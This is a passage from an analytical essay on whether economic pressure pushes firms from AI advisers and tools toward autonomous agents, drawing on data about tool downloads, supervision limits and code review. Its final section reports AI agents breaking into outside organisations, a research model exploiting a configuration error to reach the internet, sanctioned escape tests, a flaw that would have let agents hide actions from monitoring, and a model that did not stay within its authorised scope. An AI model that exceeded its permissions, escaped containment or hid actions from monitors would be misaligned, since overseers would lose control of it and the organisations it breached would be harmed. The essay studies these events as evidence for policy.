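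He also thinks it may be hard to build such an adviser so that nobody can easily make it autonomous, since adding a scaffold might be enough. He suggests training systems that have little ability to plan, but that would also make them worse at the long and unfamiliar tasks for which people want a general adviser. He also suggests building oracles that avoid questions about what to do, which would rule out much of the advice that companies pay for.

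He also has doubts about advisers far more capable than the people they advise. He thinks it is misleading to call their output advice if those people can't understand the reasons for it, or tell whether the system could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite. Limiting autonomy doesn't address this problem. In Aguirre's scheme, the cap on computation would have to keep advisers from becoming that capable, and he acknowledges that better algorithms could make the cap less effective over time.

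A company could also claim that its adviser has little autonomy while barely reviewing its recommendations. If the system makes 2,000 recommendations a day and one employee approves them all in eight hours, each gets about 14 seconds of review. Aguirre's standard rules this out because it requires people to be "deeply and centrally involved" and to make the important decisions themselves. To enforce it, a regulator would have to find out how long reviewers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one. A company trying to save money on review would have a reason to make those figures look better than they are.

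## What developers and buyers have chosen since 2024

Researchers have begun to collect the kind of figures Aguirre's regulator would need on what AI systems can do and how closely people check them. If the pressures Branwen describes are strong, we should see companies giving their software more ways to act and having people approve less of what it does. Pressure towards generality should show up separately, in companies choosing one broad model where they could have used several narrow ones.

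### Software that reads and software that acts

Since November 2024, many developers have connected language models to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published. An MCP server is a small program that offers a model one or more functions, such as searching a calendar or sending an email. Developers call these functions tools, even though a system that uses them may be an agent.

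*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 such tools from public repositories and used a language model to sort them into three types. Perception tools let a model read data, reasoning tools let it analyse data, and action tools let it change something outside itself. Searching for concert tickets counts as perception, and sending cryptocurrency counts as action. When 14 people with postgraduate degrees each labelled 100 tools, they agreed with the language model's labels 81% of the time.

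For about a fifth of the servers, Stein could also count monthly downloads. Action tools' share of these downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

Much of the increase came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Stein classes these as general-purpose because an agent that can click and type can do most of what a person does at a screen. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of servers that can act. People were choosing general-purpose tools more often even though the tools' share of published servers stayed near 21%.

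An agent with a browser can use an airline's website without anyone first writing code to connect it to that airline. This also makes the agent about as hard to restrict as one with a command line.

These figures measure what an agent can do, not how much it does without approval. Stein points out that autonomy depends on how the owner configures the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask permission before running a command or carry out many steps from a single request.

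Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, because Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 3 tools for reading pages and 17 for clicking and typing, someone who installs it only to read the news adds 3 to the count for perception and 17 to the count for action. Part of the rise could therefore come from the popularity of servers that bundle many action tools. Stein also warns that the data exclude private software and many of the systems that companies run every day, and so may mostly show what developers are trying out.

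Software development accounts for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads, so we can't infer much from this data about hospitals or law firms. Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as editing files. Medical tools, for instance, tend to process images and don't authorise prescriptions. Finance is an exception. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein did not measure how many payments the agents made or how many of those went wrong.

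Downloads of tools that only read or analyse must have grown greatly even as action tools took a larger share, because total downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. Developers seem to have added agents that act without giving up software that reads and reports.

### A few steps at a time

Companies that deploy agents often limit how long they run without human intervention. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the systems whose builders answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Experimental systems ran for longer, so developers seem to tighten the limits when they release systems to real users.

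In 16 of the 20 interviews, people had fixed the order of the work in advance. One system helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it chooses how to do each step. Another investigates software faults and writes a bug report for the engineers. It can read a company's systems but can't change them. Its developers call it an agent, but it is a tool under Karnofsky's definition.

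The teams gave practical reasons for these limits, and reliability was their biggest problem. A person who checks after every ten steps can stop a mistake from affecting later steps. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may remain as a deliberate design principle. However, if the limits exist because the software is unreliable, companies will have less reason to keep them as it becomes more reliable.

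The researchers conducted the interviews and survey from April to November 2025 and found many participants through their own professional networks and events. A limit on steps is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a single step can delete a database or send a payment.

Claude Code's longest stretches of independent work grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic measured how long the program works before it hands control back to the user. The 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may have held the median steady, because they give the program less freedom than experienced users do. Longer runs do not necessarily mean less supervision, since a programmer may watch the screen throughout.

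Chatbots are still the most common form of AI in business. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people at companies and other organisations in May and June. About 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, meaning it had moved beyond trials, while about 20% said the same of agents. Chatbots mostly leave the next step to the user, so the survey suggests that something close to tool AI remained more widespread than agents.

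Agents are spreading quickly among large organisations. In 2026, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. A large firm can spread the cost of setting up and supervising an agent over more work, which may explain some of the difference.

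### Faster code, slower software

The financial results are less impressive. About 37% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had added to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, the same as a year earlier, though 80% said it had made them personally more productive. The 37% includes any gain in profit, however small, so it would stay the same if firms that were already benefiting began to benefit more. Still, large firms' use of agents has grown faster than the number of firms reporting a profit from AI. Their demand must rest partly on expected gains, or on fear of falling behind.

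Software development shows where some of the gains disappear. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared what each developer did after adopting an AI product with what a similarly active developer did after the same week a year earlier.

AI coding products belong to three generations. The first, autocomplete, is a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it suggests code as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores the suggestion. The second consists of agents that edit code while the developer works alongside them. The third consists of agents that take an assignment and work on it alone until they finish. After adopting all three, developers produced much more code but only slightly more finished software.

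| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The three generations also allow a rough comparison between tools and agents. Autocomplete alone raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. On these figures, supervised agents raised commits by about 70% over autocomplete, and agents working alone added only another 17%. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and 30% with all three. Agents therefore raised output more than autocomplete did, but developers could get much of that gain while still supervising them.

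Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If code and review matter equally at one stage of production and the amount of review stays fixed, that elasticity implies that doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This limit resembles the one in Branwen's argument from Amdahl's law, and it gives companies the same reason to automate the human steps next.

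Consumers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on three of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study covers public code and doesn't measure quality directly, so we can't tell from it whether the extra code is more or less dangerous than earlier code.

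### Who reviews the extra work

One company automated much of its code review. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

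| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of the company's pull requests but a larger number, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, while the number no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Some of the human review was also thin. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved without comment about twice as many as before.

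This closely matches what the economic argument predicts. The company set a target for output, the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, and automatic review filled much of the gap, without anyone having to decide that engineers should stop supervising AI.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results are reassuring about ordinary faults, but they cover only what somebody noticed. A security hole that both the engineers and the AI reviewer missed would not show up as a reversal. He and colleagues also note that reversals do not measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

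The company was unusually favourable to AI. It paid for the software without limiting its use, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output doubled in the raw figures, but the estimate adjusts for changes that affected the whole company. Developers chose when to start using AI, so keen adopters may differ from the others in ways the analysis missed.

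Other organisations haven't cut human review as sharply. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a share that has held steady since early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI involvement. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

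Review is much rarer for work that agents submit themselves. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) sampled about 33,600 pull requests that agents submitted to popular public projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. A maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment, so the 61% is an upper limit on the share that nobody checked. A regulator would also have difficulty telling careful human oversight from none, since both can leave the same record.

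### Specialists and general models

The evidence is clearer that developers choose general models. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used proprietary general models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Fourteen teams did no further training on their models. They said that even expensive models cost little compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time the models saved, and that a model they had trained further would need retraining whenever its supplier released a new version.

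Most of the exceptions are ones we would expect, given the expense and speed of general models. One team trained its own model for maintaining computer infrastructure because a general one would have been too expensive at its level of use. Three of the four teams that needed answers within a strict time limit also adapted a model to their task.

General models have replaced some specialised systems. In July 2024 DeepMind's mathematics systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five of six, working in ordinary English within the competition's time limit of four and a half hours. DeepMind no longer needed a separate system for the competition, but it had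 given this version of Gemini extra training in mathematics, so the result doesn't show that specialised training has stopped being useful.

Specialized AI systems have competed better with general-purpose models where the data look nothing like text. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting system alongside its physics-based model, and it reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. AlphaFold has a similarly fixed task, predicting protein structures. Both tasks have large scientific datasets and answers that people can eventually check against measurements, and neither requires software that can interpret an unfamiliar request.

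Three of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used specialist models for fields such as chemistry but still paired them with a general reasoning model. This resembles Drexler's arrangement of specialists and a coordinator. Good chemistry models may increase the demand for a general planner, because the planner can do more with them.

General agents can also produce narrow software. About 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding agents. The replacement may be an ordinary program that only calculates invoices. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. A company that relies on general agents to write its software may still prefer passive programs for its daily work.

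None of these choices requires autonomy. Gemini's olympiad solutions and the weather forecasts are outputs for people to read. Since 2024 buyers have often readily accepted general-purpose systems while limiting what those systems can do unsupervised, so the pressure to adopt general models appears stronger than the pressure to remove human supervision.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers have also paused some training and testing of their own models. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Claude models had breached three organisations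 during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI stopped again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet on 20 September. This time it paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

To test the new defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI's engineers had not known about, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in its defences before training resumed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let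 agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations in October that it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs.

These pauses show that a leading developer will accept some delay after a serious incident. They are weak evidence of a turn towards tools, because in each case the company changed the conditions for training or testing agents but kept building them. Removing internet access limits what an agent can do during training, but not what customers will later connect it to.

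Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised. OpenAI gave up or postponed revenue from a more capable agent, so commercial pressure alone did not determine its decision.

But customers also have reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions, since it might delete their files or spend their money. Shelving the release therefore largely served both safety and profit. The decision doesn't show whether a developer would hold back a system in the harder case, where the system obeys its customers perfectly but harms other people.
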